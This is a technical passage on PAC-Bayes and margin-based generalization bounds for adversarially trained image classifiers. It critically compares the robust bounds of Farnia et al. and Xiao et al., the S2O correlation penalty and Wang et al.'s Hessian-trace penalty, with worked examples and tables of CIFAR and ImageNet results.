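The product appears because a disturbance in one layer passes through all the later ones, and each can stretch it by its spectral norm.

The proof then makes the noise as large as the margin condition allows. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior of the same variance, the KL divergence $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ becomes proportional to $\Phi(w)/\mu^2$, where

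$$\Phi(w)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_2^2\ \sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}$$

is the spectral complexity. Because this noise level depends on the trained weights, the proof takes a union bound over a grid of possible norms, a step that the AWP derivation lacks.

Suppose a network has three layers, each with spectral norm 2 and Frobenius norm 6. The product of the squared spectral norms is $4^3=64$, each ratio of squared Frobenius norm to squared spectral norm is $36/4=9$, and $\Phi=64\times27=1{,}728$. Doubling all the weights multiplies $\Phi$ by 64, but it also multiplies every score, and therefore every margin, by 8. If the threshold $\mu$ scales with the margins, $\Phi/\mu^2$ stays the same, so a large spectral complexity matters only when the margins have not grown to match.

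### The worst-case input moves with the weights

In the robust version, an example's margin is the smallest one over all altered inputs within distance $\epsilon$. The step that limits the noise relies on the input staying fixed while the weights move, as it does in ordinary training, so that the change in the scores shrinks to zero with the noise. This step fails in adversarial training because the worst altered input moves with the weights, by a distance that need not shrink with the noise.

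For example, suppose two altered versions of an image have almost the same margin. On the first, the correct class scores 2 and its closest rival 1.01, a margin of 0.99. On the second, the scores are 10 and 9, a margin of 1. The first image is the worst one because its margin is smaller. If a slight change in the weights lowers the second margin to 0.98, the second image becomes the worst, and the correct class's score on the worst image jumps from 2 to 10. Such a jump is possible however small the noise in the weights is.

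Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, dealt with this problem by assuming that the altered input changes smoothly with the weights. They analysed three specific attacks instead of the true worst case. The simplest, the fast gradient method, takes one step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the input, so the alteration is $\epsilon g/\|g\|$. If $g$ is close to zero, a small change in the weights can reverse its direction and move the altered input by $2\epsilon$. To prevent this, they assume that $\|g\|\ge\kappa$ for some fixed $\kappa>0$, for every label and at every input within $\epsilon$ of the possible data. They also require smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and spectral norms that don't differ too much between layers.

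Their bound has the same form as the ordinary one, but with $(1+C)^2\,\Phi(w)$ in place of $\Phi(w)$, where

$$C=\frac{\epsilon}{\kappa}\ \prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_2\ \sum_{l=1}^{L}\prod_{j=1}^{l}\|W_j\|_2$$

(Xiao and colleagues print the factor without the square.) As $\kappa$ goes to 0, both $C$ and the bound grow without limit. For five layers with spectral norm 1 and $\epsilon=2.44$, the attack size that Farnia and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, $C$ is 122 when $\kappa=0.1$, and the main part of the bound is 123 times larger than without the factor. When $\kappa=0.01$, it is 1,221 times larger.

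The projected gradient method repeats such steps, and the factor can grow geometrically with the number of steps. With $\kappa=0.1$ and 15 steps of the size that Farnia and colleagues used, the same five-layer network would have a bound more than $10^{22}$ times larger. Their third attack penalizes distance instead of fixing a radius. Its extra factor depends on how far the penalty exceeds a limit on the curvature of the loss in input space.

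The theorem's assumption that the gradient norm stays above a positive minimum is strong for a trained classifier. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as a network becomes confident in the correct answer, and training increases that confidence. Farnia and colleagues plotted the gradient norms of a spectrally normalized AlexNet (an early convolutional network) on its CIFAR-10 training images and concluded that the condition seems to hold. But the theorem needs it to hold at every input near the possible data, not only at the training images. The network's spectral normalization, which Farnia and colleagues derived from their bound, caps the norm of each layer during training.

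### A robust bound without the gradient assumption

Xiao and colleagues removed the assumption by following the worst margin instead of the worst input. In the example of the two altered images, the scores jump but the worst margin only falls from 0.99 to 0.98. For classes $i$ and $j$, they define the robust margin operator

$$\mathrm{RM}(f_w(x),i,j)=\inf_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\big(f_w(x')[i]-f_w(x')[j]\big)$$

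where $f_w(x')[i]$ is the score of class $i$. It is the smallest lead of class $i$ over class $j$ that any allowed alteration can leave.

Their key lemma applies to any function $g_w(x)$ with a single number as output. Suppose a change of weights from $w$ to $w'$ changes the function at each fixed input by at most

$$|g_w(x)-g_{w'}(x)|\le\sum_{l=1}^{L}A_l\,\|x\|\,\|W_l-W_l'\|$$

Then the worst case of $g$ over all inputs within $\epsilon$ of $x$ obeys the same inequality with $\|x\|+\epsilon$ in place of $\|x\|$.

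To prove this, let $a$ be the worst input for $w$ and $b$ the worst input for $w'$, and suppose that $g_w(a)\ge g_{w'}(b)$. Since $a$ minimizes $g_w$, we have $g_w(a)\le g_w(b)$, and so

$$0\le g_w(a)-g_{w'}(b)\le g_w(b)-g_{w'}(b)$$

The right-hand side compares the two sets of weights at the same input $b$, so the original inequality applies, with $\|b\| \le \|x\|+\epsilon$. If $g_{w'}(b)$ is larger instead, the same argument works at $a$. The proof does not use the distance between $a$ and $b$, so it needs no limit on how far the worst input moves.

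A linear classifier with weights $w=(3,4)$ has margin $w\cdot x=10$ on the positive example $x=(2,1)$. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the worst alteration moves $x$ directly against $w$, to $(1.7,0.6)$, and reduces the margin to 7.5. If the weights change to $w'=(4,3)$, the worst input becomes $(1.6,0.7)$ and the robust margin rises by 1 to 8.5. At the fixed input $(1.7,0.6)$, the margin rises by 1.1, which is indeed at least as much. The lemma's upper bound on the change in robust margin is $(\|x\|+\epsilon)\,\|w-w'\|=2.74\times1.41=3.87$.

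The factor $\|x\|+\epsilon$ in the lemma can't be reduced in general. For the misclassified example $x=(-0.6,-0.8)$, changing the weights from $(3,4)$ to $(3.3,4.4)$ lowers the robust margin from $-7.5$ to $-8.25$. This change of 0.75 equals the lemma's upper bound, $(1+0.5)\times0.5$.

Small gradients cause no problem here. The gradient of a linear margin with respect to the input is $w$, so weights of $(0.01,0)$ give a gradient of norm 0.01. Changing the weights to $(-0.01,0)$ moves the worst input for $x=(2,1)$ from $(1.5,1)$ to $(2.5,1)$, the full $2\epsilon$. But the robust margin only changes from 0.015 to $-0.025$, and this change of 0.04 is within the lemma's limit of 0.055.

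Applying the lemma to the difference between each pair of class scores, Xiao and colleagues show that noise $U_l$ changes every robust margin by at most

$$2e(B+\epsilon)\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_2\ \sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\|U_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_2}$$

where $B$ is the largest norm of any input. The rest of the ordinary proof then goes through once its condition on the scores becomes a condition on robust margins. Let $R_\mu$ and $\hat R_\mu$ now stand for the robust margin errors, and let $h$ be the largest number of units in a layer. For any $\delta$ and $\mu$ above zero, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, all weights $w$ satisfy

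$$R_0(w)-\hat R_\mu(w)\le O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi(w)+\ln(Ln/\delta)}{\mu^2 n}}\right)$$

The theorem covers ReLU networks and the true worst case within $\epsilon$, so it bounds the error under every attack up to that size. At $\epsilon=0$ it reduces to the 2017 bound for ordinary training. Earlier robust bounds used other techniques, such as Rademacher complexity and covering numbers. Each applied only to shallow networks, bounded a substitute for the adversarial loss, or was larger than its counterpart for ordinary training.

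### Where the larger robust gap can enter the bound

Earlier robust bounds contained terms that ordinary bounds didn't. Xiao and colleagues attribute these terms "solely" to the mathematics and reject them as an explanation for the larger gap. Their theorem shows that the guarantee doesn't need $\kappa$. But a quantity can affect the actual gap without appearing in an upper bound on it, and this bound is loose enough to allow this, since its computed value on CIFAR-10 exceeds $10^9$.

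The attack radius barely affects the bound directly. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the attack may change each by up to 8/255, a common setting, the factor $B+\epsilon$ is only about 3% larger than $B$. But the robust gap on CIFAR-10 is more than four times the ordinary one. If the bound reflects this difference, it must do so through the trained weights' effect on the margins and the spectral complexity.

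Xiao and colleagues expect adversarial training to lead to smaller margins and larger weight norms. Adversarial perturbations can bring examples of different classes closer together, which reduces the margins. They trained VGG-19 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and report that adversarial training led to much larger spectral complexity than ordinary training. They suggest this likely contributes to the robust generalization gap.

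That comparison doesn't establish a cause. Networks from the two kinds of training differ in many ways, and the theorem doesn't explain why adversarial training produces weights with large norms relative to their margins. Spectral complexity also can't explain why a single adversarially trained network has a larger gap on attacked images than on unaltered ones, because the weights, and therefore $\Phi$, are the same in both cases. Only the margins can differ. If the data themselves make robust learning harder, as in the toy problem of Schmidt and colleagues, this can affect the bound only through the trained network's weights and margins.

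Xiao and colleagues extend the bound to an arbitrary set of allowed alterations by replacing $B+\epsilon$ with $D$, the largest norm of any altered input. The complexity term then depends on the attack only through $D$. For example, an attack that can shuffle an image's pixels could make most images unrecognizable, but it leaves their norms unchanged, so $D=B$ and the formula for the complexity term is the same as with no attack.

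They also extend the theorem to a simplified residual network, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Every spectral norm in $\Phi$ becomes $\|W_l\|_2+1$, where the 1 accounts for the added input, so the product never falls below 1, however small the weights are. The published proof is brief and leaves a gap, because the original argument rescales the layers to equal spectral norm, which doesn't change what a plain ReLU network computes but does change what a residual one computes. A separate noise level for each layer, with its own grid of priors, would probably fix this.

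### What norms imply about flatness

These bounds do not include the robust loss at shifted weights, which AWP minimizes. They are related to flatness in only one direction. If the spectral norms are small relative to the robust margins, the limit on margin changes guarantees that a small shift in the weights causes few new errors. In the linear example, a shift of half a percent of the weight norm changes the robust margin of 7.5 by at most 0.07.

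The converse does not hold, because a network can tolerate weight shifts on real images even when its spectral norms are large. The product of norms describes the worst case, in which every layer stretches the disturbance by the maximum amount. AWP could therefore make a network much flatter without lowering $\Phi(w)/\mu^2$. These bounds would support AWP only if training with it lowered this ratio, which has to be tested by experiment. They give a more direct reason to penalize the norms themselves, as Farnia and colleagues did.

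The noise in the proof is also far smaller than AWP's perturbation. For a network with 19 layers of 512 units, a spectral norm of 2 in each layer, altered inputs of norm at most 50, and a margin threshold of 1, Xiao and colleagues' formula sets $\sigma$ to about $10^{-12}$. AWP typically shifts a layer's weights by half a percent, which would be more than ten million times the length of the noise in that layer. Noise this small would hardly change a real network's loss, so the bound gives almost no information about flatness at the scale of AWP's perturbation.

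### Correlated weights and S2O

The bounds above use independent noise in every weight. *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2022) allows the noise within a layer to be correlated, but keeps different layers uncorrelated. It uses the resulting bound to motivate a training penalty called S2O (second-order statistics optimization). This first version builds on Farnia and colleagues' theorem, so its bound also depends on $\kappa$. The extended version, *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, March 2026), builds on Xiao and colleagues' theorem instead.

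Let $R_l$ be the correlation matrix of the noise in layer $l$, and let $R_l^c=\mathbb{E}[U_l^\top U_l]/\sigma^2$ and $R_l^r=\mathbb{E}[U_lU_l^\top]/\sigma^2$ summarize the correlations between its columns and between its rows. The 2026 bound on the robust gap is

$$O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2c^2\,\Phi(w)\Big(\sum_l\big(\|R_l^c\|_2^{1/2}+\|R_l^r\|_2^{1/2}\big)\Big)^2-\sum_l\ln\det R_l+\ln(Ln/\delta)}{\mu^2n}}\right)$$

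where $c$ depends on the width and depth of the network. Correlations affect the bound in two ways. They can make the noise matrices larger in spectral norm, and they raise the KL divergence by lowering the determinant of $R_l$. For two weights with correlation 0.5, the determinant is 0.75 and the added term is $-\ln 0.75=0.29$. With independent noise it is zero.

Independent noise minimizes this bound. It is the only noise whose correlation matrix has determinant 1, the maximum, and it also minimizes $\|R_l^c\|_2$ and $\|R_l^r\|_2$. The PAC-Bayes theorem allows any choice of posterior, so we can choose independent noise for any network and get the lowest value without changing how the network is trained. The theorem alone therefore gives no reason to train with S2O. The argument for S2O works only if $R_l$ describes a property of the trained network.

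Jin and colleagues make that link with a Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the loss's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This only partly brings curvature back into the argument, because S2O depends on correlations, which don't change when the whole Hessian is multiplied by ten. S2O therefore responds only to how the curvature is arranged across the weights, not to its overall size.

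Several further approximations separate the bound from the algorithm. Jin and colleagues replace the spectral norms and the determinant with a single quantity, the squared Frobenius norm of $R_l$. They prove that lowering it moves the other terms in the right direction when all the correlations in a layer are equal, and they check other cases by simulating 10,000 random nine-dimensional matrices. They then approximate each layer's Hessian as a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one built from the activations entering the layer and the other from the loss's curvature with respect to the layer's output. The penalty keeps only the activation matrix, inverted and normalized, and the experiments compute it only at the last layer. In practice, S2O adds

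$$\alpha\left(\|\mathbf{A}_{x}\|_F^2+\|\mathbf{A}_{x'}\|_F^2\right)$$

to the training loss, where $\mathbf{A}_x$ and $\mathbf{A}_{x'}$ are the normalized inverse matrices for unaltered and altered images and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In plots covering part of the weights, Jin and colleagues found that S2O did lower the spectral norms of the correlation matrices and raise the determinant, as they intended.

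Replacing Farnia and colleagues' theorem with Xiao and colleagues' removed a factor that could be infinite but left the penalty unchanged. Jin and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that their correlation terms were unrelated to that factor. The two versions also report the same main results with AWP. These experiments use TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's predictions on unaltered and altered images. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, first against 20 steps of projected gradient descent and then against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks.

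| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.8 / 48.6 | 56.8 / 52.7 | 32.1 / 26.9 |
| TRADES + S2O | 55.2 / 49.5 | 58.3 / 54.1 | 33.1 / 27.6 |
| TRADES + AWP | 56.2 / 51.7 | 59.7 / 56.2 | 34.0 / 28.5 |
| TRADES + AWP + S2O | 57.3 / 52.4 | 61.1 / 55.9 | 36.0 / 29.9 |

AWP alone improved robustness more than S2O alone in all three settings, and by more than twice as much under AutoAttack. Adding S2O to AWP changed the AutoAttack results by +0.7, −0.3 and +1.4 points. Jin and colleagues report standard deviations below 0.40 points over three runs, so the 0.3-point drop could be noise. The two methods seem to do partly different things, but the results don't show that either works by lowering a bound.

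Jin and colleagues varied $\alpha$ for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training, which tests more directly whether the penalty shrinks the gap.

| α | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap | AutoAttack (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 48.3 |
| 0.2 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 | 47.8 |
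| 0.3 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 46.5 |
| 0.4 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 | 46.7 |

Up to $\alpha=0.1$, the gap shrinks mostly because test robustness improves. Beyond that, it shrinks because training robustness falls faster than test robustness. At $\alpha=0.3$, where the gap is smallest, AutoAttack accuracy is lower than without S2O. Even the largest gap in the table is far below the 41-point gap in the AWP paper for a similar network after 200 epochs. Robust training accuracy was 84% there, compared with 62% here, so the table's measurements probably come from earlier in training, before most of the gap had opened.

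The 2026 version also tests S2O on vision transformers. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, S2O raised AutoAttack accuracy from 64.2% to 66.4% for a ViT-B and from 60.2% to 63.6% for the smaller DeiT-S. On CIFAR-10 the gains were 0.6 and 1.1 points. These gains are evidence for the penalty, but the bound doesn't predict them, because the theorem covers feed-forward ReLU networks and a transformer's attention layers multiply activations by one another.

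## Robust bounds that contain loss curvature and are minimized in training

Margin bounds lose the flatness term when they are converted from bounds on noisy copies of the trained network to bounds on the network itself. Wang and colleagues kept both the noisy copies and the flatness term, and used a linear form of the PAC-Bayes bound to derive a training penalty on the average curvature of the robust loss. Because the theorem averages over noise, this penalty matches it more closely than AWP's search for worst-case weight perturbations.

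### The linear form of the bound

In the bound behind AWP, the KL divergence sits under a square root, so the cost of increasing it depends on how large it already is. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a linear form. For any $\beta>0$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[R(\theta)]\le\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\hat R(\theta)]+\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+C(\delta,\beta,n)$$

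The last term doesn't depend on $Q$. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives $C=\ln(1/\delta)/\beta+\beta/(8n)$.

For a fixed $\beta$, the best posterior is the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to $p(\theta)\,e^{-\beta\hat R(\theta)}$. It shifts probability from the prior towards networks with low training loss, and the shift is stronger when $\beta$ is large.

A large $\beta$ reduces the KL divergence's contribution to the bound but raises $\beta/(8n)$. In the two-weight example with $\sigma=0.7$, the linear bound is 0.14 for $\beta=1{,}000$ and 0.23 for $\beta=10{,}000$, which equals the number of training examples. The best possible $\beta$ would reduce the terms after the training loss to $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))/(2n)}$, giving a square-root bound again. But that $\beta$ depends on the posterior, so nobody can fix it in advance.

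### Where the trace comes from

The Gibbs distribution over the weights of a large network is too complicated to work with, so Wang and colleagues minimize over Gaussians instead. Their prior has mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$ in each weight. The posterior has mean $w$ and its own variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each weight. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the robust training loss $\rho$ at $w$. For a small shift $u$,

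$$\rho(w+u)=\rho(w)+u\cdot\nabla\rho(w)+\tfrac12u^\top Hu+\dots$$

The noise is symmetric, so the first-order and third-order terms average to zero. It is also independent between weights, so only the diagonal of $H$ survives in the second-order term:

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]\approx\rho(w)+\frac12\sum_i\sigma_i^2H_{ii}$$

Adding the KL divergence over $\beta$ and minimizing over each variance gives $\sigma_i^2=\sigma_0^2/(1+\beta\sigma_0^2H_{ii})$, so weights with high curvature get less noise. With these variances, the part of the bound that depends on the weights is

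$$\rho(w)+\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2}+\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_i\ln\left(1+\beta\sigma_0^2H_{ii}\right)$$

Finally, Wang and colleagues replace $\ln(1+x)$ by $x$ and obtain their training objective:

$$\min_w\ \left\{\rho(w)+\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2}+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H\right\}$$

The trace of the Hessian, $\mathrm{Tr}\,H$, is the sum of its diagonal entries $H_{ii}$ and equals the sum of the curvatures along any complete set of perpendicular directions.

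Replacing the logarithm with the trace term undoes the minimization over the variances, giving the same objective as setting every $\sigma_i$ equal to $\sigma_0$ from the start. The bound remains valid because $\ln(1+x)\le x$, but it can become much looser. In the two-weight example each $H_{ii}$ is 0.2, and with $\beta=1{,}000$ and $\sigma_0=0.7$ the best noise level is only 0.07. The logarithmic term is then 0.005 and gives a full bound of 0.05, whereas the trace term is 0.098 and gives a full bound of 0.14. The approximation is much better when $\beta\sigma_0^2H_{ii}$ is small, as it may be for most weights of a large network.

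The terms dropped from the expansion are a bigger problem, since they can have either sign. Wang and colleagues write them as $O(\sigma_0^4)$ and suggest $\sigma_0^2=1/d$, the variance of the initial weights, where $d$ is the input dimension. The error is then $O(d^{-2})$, but this treats the number of weights as a constant, and the fourth-order term alone has a contribution from every pair of weights. At that variance, the noise vector is also about as long as the initial weight vector, and a second-order expansion is unlikely to be accurate so far from $w$.

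### The penalty on the last layer

Computing the full Hessian of a large network is infeasible, and Wang and colleagues found that estimating its trace with random vectors was too noisy for training. They therefore penalize only the trace for the last layer, which turns the features $f(x')$ of an altered image into class scores. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the network gives to class $c$. The second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the weight from feature $j$ to class $c$ is $f_j(x')^2\,p_c(1-p_c)$. Summing over all features and classes gives

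$$\mathrm{Tr}\,H_{\text{top}}(x')=\|f(x')\|^2\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)$$

The penalty is the average of this quantity over the training images. The table works it out for ten classes.

| Squared feature norm | Class probabilities | Sum of $p_c(1-p_c)$ | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | all 0.1 | 0.90 | 22.5 |
| 25 | one 0.9, the rest equal | 0.19 | 4.7 |
| 25 | one 0.99, the rest equal | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 6.25 | all 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.6 |

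The trace can fall because the network becomes more confident or because its features shrink. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so confidence in a wrong class lowers the trace just as much. A network that fits its training images very confidently therefore has a small trace on them, even if it does badly on new images. Wang and colleagues list label smoothing, which reduces confidence, among the remedies for robust overfitting, but their own penalty falls as confidence rises. They don't test the effects of confidence and feature norm separately.

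If the features were all zero, the trace would be zero, but the network's predictions would be no better than chance. Wang and colleagues warn that a strong penalty early in training can lead to such a "flat highland" instead of a flat minimum. On ImageNet, a large image dataset with 1,000 classes, increasing the penalty during training worked better than keeping it constant.

The formula also treats the altered image $x'$ as fixed when the weights change. As in the two earlier studies that reused altered images, this can underestimate how much the robust loss rises, and therefore its curvature.

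With TRADES, the penalty has one such term for the unaltered image and another for the altered one. Wang and colleagues treat the predictions on the unaltered image as constant in part of the calculation because this made training more stable. The resulting penalty is not the exact trace, even for the last layer.

### Does the last layer control the rest?

To check whether the restricted penalty flattens the whole network, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on 500 points from "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The dataset and the network, which had about 10,400 weights, were small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. They trained for 100 epochs with no penalty, with a penalty on the last layer, or with a penalty on every layer. After about 60 epochs, the last-layer penalty lowered the trace of the full Hessian nearly as much as the full penalty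 did. It covered only 200 weights but needed a coefficient ten times larger. The trace also fell without any penalty, but less.

The penalties also reduced the spread of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the loss's curvatures along perpendicular directions. This matters because the trace can fall when negative curvatures become more negative while the positive ones stay the same. On the two moons dataset, both positive and negative curvatures moved towards zero.

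Wang and colleagues support the experiment with a theorem for feed-forward ReLU networks. For each layer $i$, let $\mathcal{H}^{(i)}$ be the array with entries

$$\mathcal{H}^{(i)}_{c,j}=\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_j^{(i)}}\right)^2p_c(1-p_c)$$

where $z_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $a_j^{(i)}$ is the $j$-th input to the layer. The trace for the layer below is the squared norm of that layer's inputs times the sum of these entries over the active units. The theorem limits the largest entry in one layer by the largest in the next:

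$$\max\mathcal{H}^{(i)}\le\|W^{(i)}\|_1^2\,\max\mathcal{H}^{(i+1)}$$

Here $\|W^{(i)}\|_1$ is the largest sum of absolute weights leaving any one unit. A unit with 100 outgoing weights of size 0.1 makes the factor 100, and two such layers make it 10,000. A small value at the top therefore guarantees little about layers far below unless the weights are small too.

Moreover, the last-layer trace can fall while the trace for the layer below rises. In a ReLU network, halving the weights and biases of the second-last layer and doubling the weights of the last leaves the predictions unchanged but halves the features, so the last-layer trace falls to a quarter. The trace for the layer below becomes four times larger, because the same shift in its weights is now twice as large relative to them. The weight-norm penalty discourages this but doesn't rule it out. This effect evidently didn't dominate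 on two moons, but that toy problem is the only one for which Wang and colleagues report the full trace.

### Experiments on Vision Transformers

The main experiments use Vision Transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with attention layers. The theorem relating the layers doesn't cover this architecture. Wang and colleagues started from networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and trained them with plain adversarial training or TRADES. They compared the trace penalty with AWP, S2O and stochastic weight averaging, in which the final network's weights are a running average over training steps. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they added a million synthetic images to the training set.

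The table gives robust test accuracy in percent, first for plain adversarial training and then for TRADES. The attack is AutoAttack, which the paper describes as two gradient-based attacks, AutoPGD and AutoDLR, apparently without the other two attacks it usually includes. It can change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. ViT-L is the larger network.

| Added to training | CIFAR-10, ViT-L | CIFAR-100, ViT-L | ImageNet, ViT-B | ImageNet, ViT-L |
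|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.8 / 60.3 | 31.7 / 31.4 | 39.0 / 39.3 | 44.1 / 40.9 |
| Weight averaging | 61.7 / 60.7 | 31.7 / 32.0 | 40.0 / 39.7 | 44.3 / 44.5 |
| S2O | 60.2 / 61.6 | 31.7 / 31.6 | 39.0 / 39.3 | 46.2 / 43.6 |
| AWP | 62.4 / 60.8 | 32.6 / 32.2 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 44.0 / 43.2 |
| Trace penalty | 61.7 / 61.4 | 32.8 / 32.1 | 42.2 / 41.9 | 48.8 / 48.9 |

Wang and colleagues regard differences below about one point as insignificant, and by that standard the trace penalty and AWP perform equally well in all four CIFAR comparisons in the table. The trace penalty's clearest gain on CIFAR was with a hybrid of a ResNet-50 and a transformer trained with TRADES on CIFAR-100, where it reached 34.1% and AWP reached 32.1%.

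The ImageNet gains are larger. According to the paper, the 48.9% was a new record in 2022, 2.7 points above the best competing result, 46.2% for S2O with plain adversarial training. Within plain adversarial training the gain over S2O is 2.6 points, and within TRADES the gain over weight averaging is 4.4. The record-setting model had an ordinary accuracy of 70.1%, against 77.8% for TRADES alone. Plain adversarial training with the trace penalty was almost as robust, at 48.8%, and kept 75.8% ordinary accuracy. When the attack instead limited the Euclidean size of the change to 3.0, the trace penalty's lead over S2O in plain adversarial training was only 0.6 points for ViT-L.

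The comparison with AWP is less clear than it looks in the table. Wang and colleagues tried seven strengths and three schedules for their penalty but only five radii for AWP. On ImageNet, the best AWP radius was always the smallest they tried, 0.0001, so a smaller one might have done better. On CIFAR, only the runs with the trace penalty also had a weight-norm penalty. The reported standard errors account for the sampling of test images but not for variation between training runs.

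The trace penalty adds little overhead to training. In a test with ViT-L on CIFAR-10, it lowered training speed from 5.5 to 5.2 images per second per chip and left peak memory at 5.0 GB. AWP processed 3.7 images per second per chip and used 6.8 GB. S2O was as fast as the trace penalty but used 8.0 GB.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy only on test images for these networks. The experiments therefore show better test robustness on ImageNet, but not whether the robust generalization gap shrank, because the penalty might have raised robustness similarly on training and test images.

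### How direct is the minimization?

Wang and colleagues say their method directly minimizes the bound, but the objective they minimize in practice differs noticeably from it. Their derivation does avoid two weaknesses of the AWP argument, because it keeps the average over noise and fixes the noise level independently of the trained weights.

The largest change is that the penalty covers only the last layer, whereas the bound's flatness term covers noise in all the weights. In ViT-L on CIFAR-10, the last layer has about 10,000 weights and the transformer layers have about 300 million. The penalty therefore leaves out nearly all the directions of noise that the bound covers, on the assumption that the loss becomes flat in those directions as well.

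The strengths of the two penalties don't come from the bound either. In theory, the trace has coefficient $\lambda=\sigma_0^2/2$ and the squared weight norm has coefficient $\gamma=1/(2\beta\sigma_0^2)$. Wang and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ at a value they found reasonable and chose the $\lambda$ that gave the best results. For ViT-L on ImageNet with plain adversarial training, that was 0.0005, close to what the suggested $\sigma_0^2=1/d$ implies for a layer with 1,024 inputs. For the same network, it was 0.00001 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. These two values imply prior variances that differ by a factor of a thousand, though the network and the number of training images are the same.

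The two coefficients determine $\beta=1/(4\gamma\lambda)$. For CIFAR-10, $\gamma=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.00001$ give $\beta=25$ million. With about 1.05 million training images, the constant $\beta/(8n)$ is about 3, which makes the bound on the error rate vacuous before any other term is added. The difficulty is that the setting with the best accuracy need not have the lowest bound. Trying several coefficients is not a problem in itself, because a union bound over 21 settings would add only $\ln 21\approx3$ to the KL divergence.

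The training loss, cross-entropy, is unbounded here too, so the simple formula for $C$ doesn't apply. A linear bound can still hold, but $C$ then depends on how widely the loss varies across networks drawn from the prior, and it can be very large or even infinite. The size of $C$ doesn't affect which posterior is best, because $C$ doesn't depend on the posterior, but it does leave the minimized value without a known guarantee. The synthetic CIFAR images also violate the bound's assumptions, because they are not independent draws from the distribution of real images.

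Negative curvature can also make the derivation fail. Cross-entropy is convex in the last layer's weights, so the last-layer trace is never negative. But the full Hessian of a deep network usually has some negative eigenvalues, and Wang and colleagues say that theirs is not positive semidefinite in general. Curvatures of 100 and −100 in two directions add up to a trace of zero, although the loss is flat in neither. For small noise this cancellation is correct, because the average loss doesn't change to second order. But if some $H_{ii}$ is below $-1/(\beta\sigma_0^2)$, the formula for the best variance gives a negative number. With $\beta=50{,}000$ and $\sigma_0^2=1/1{,}024$, this happens when a diagonal entry is below about −0.0205.

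### Hessian bounds for ordinary training

Similar bounds exist for ordinary training, and their authors claim a much closer match with measured gaps. Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, study networks that start from pretrained weights. They centre the prior on those weights instead of zero, so only the change $v_i$ in each layer $i$ counts. The main term of their bound is proportional to

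$$\sum_i\sqrt{\frac{\max_{(x,y)}v_i^\top H_i^+v_i}{n}}$$

where $H_i^+$ is the layer's Hessian without its negative eigenvalues, so negative curvature can't cancel positive curvature. A change of length 1 along a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes as much as a change of length 0.1 along one with curvature 1. Ju and colleagues found that this measure tracked the gap across seven fine-tuning methods. But the maximum runs over all possible data, and they suggest taking it over the training, validation and test sets together. A value computed that way uses the test data whose error it is supposed to predict.

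Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, replace this measure with the trace. For a loss between 0 and $M$ and any small constant $c>0$, they prove that with high probability

$$R(w)\le(1+c)\left(\hat R(w)+\sqrt{\frac{M\alpha r^2}{n}}\right)+O\left(n^{-3/4}\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

Here $r$ is the largest allowed distance from the pretrained weights, and $\alpha$ is the largest trace for any allowed network on any possible example. The square root comes from balancing two terms of a linear PAC-Bayes bound. More noise raises the loss in proportion to $\alpha$ and lowers the KL divergence, which is at most $r^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

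Zhang and colleagues call this bound non-vacuous, meaning that it matches the scale of the observed gaps, not that the complete bound is below 1. In their measurements on trained networks, the trace predicted the average rise in loss under noise to within 3%, which supports the second-order expansion at the noise levels they used. They also plot the trace beside the generalization gap during training. In these measurements, they replace $\alpha$, a maximum over all allowed networks and all data, with the trace of one network on available data.

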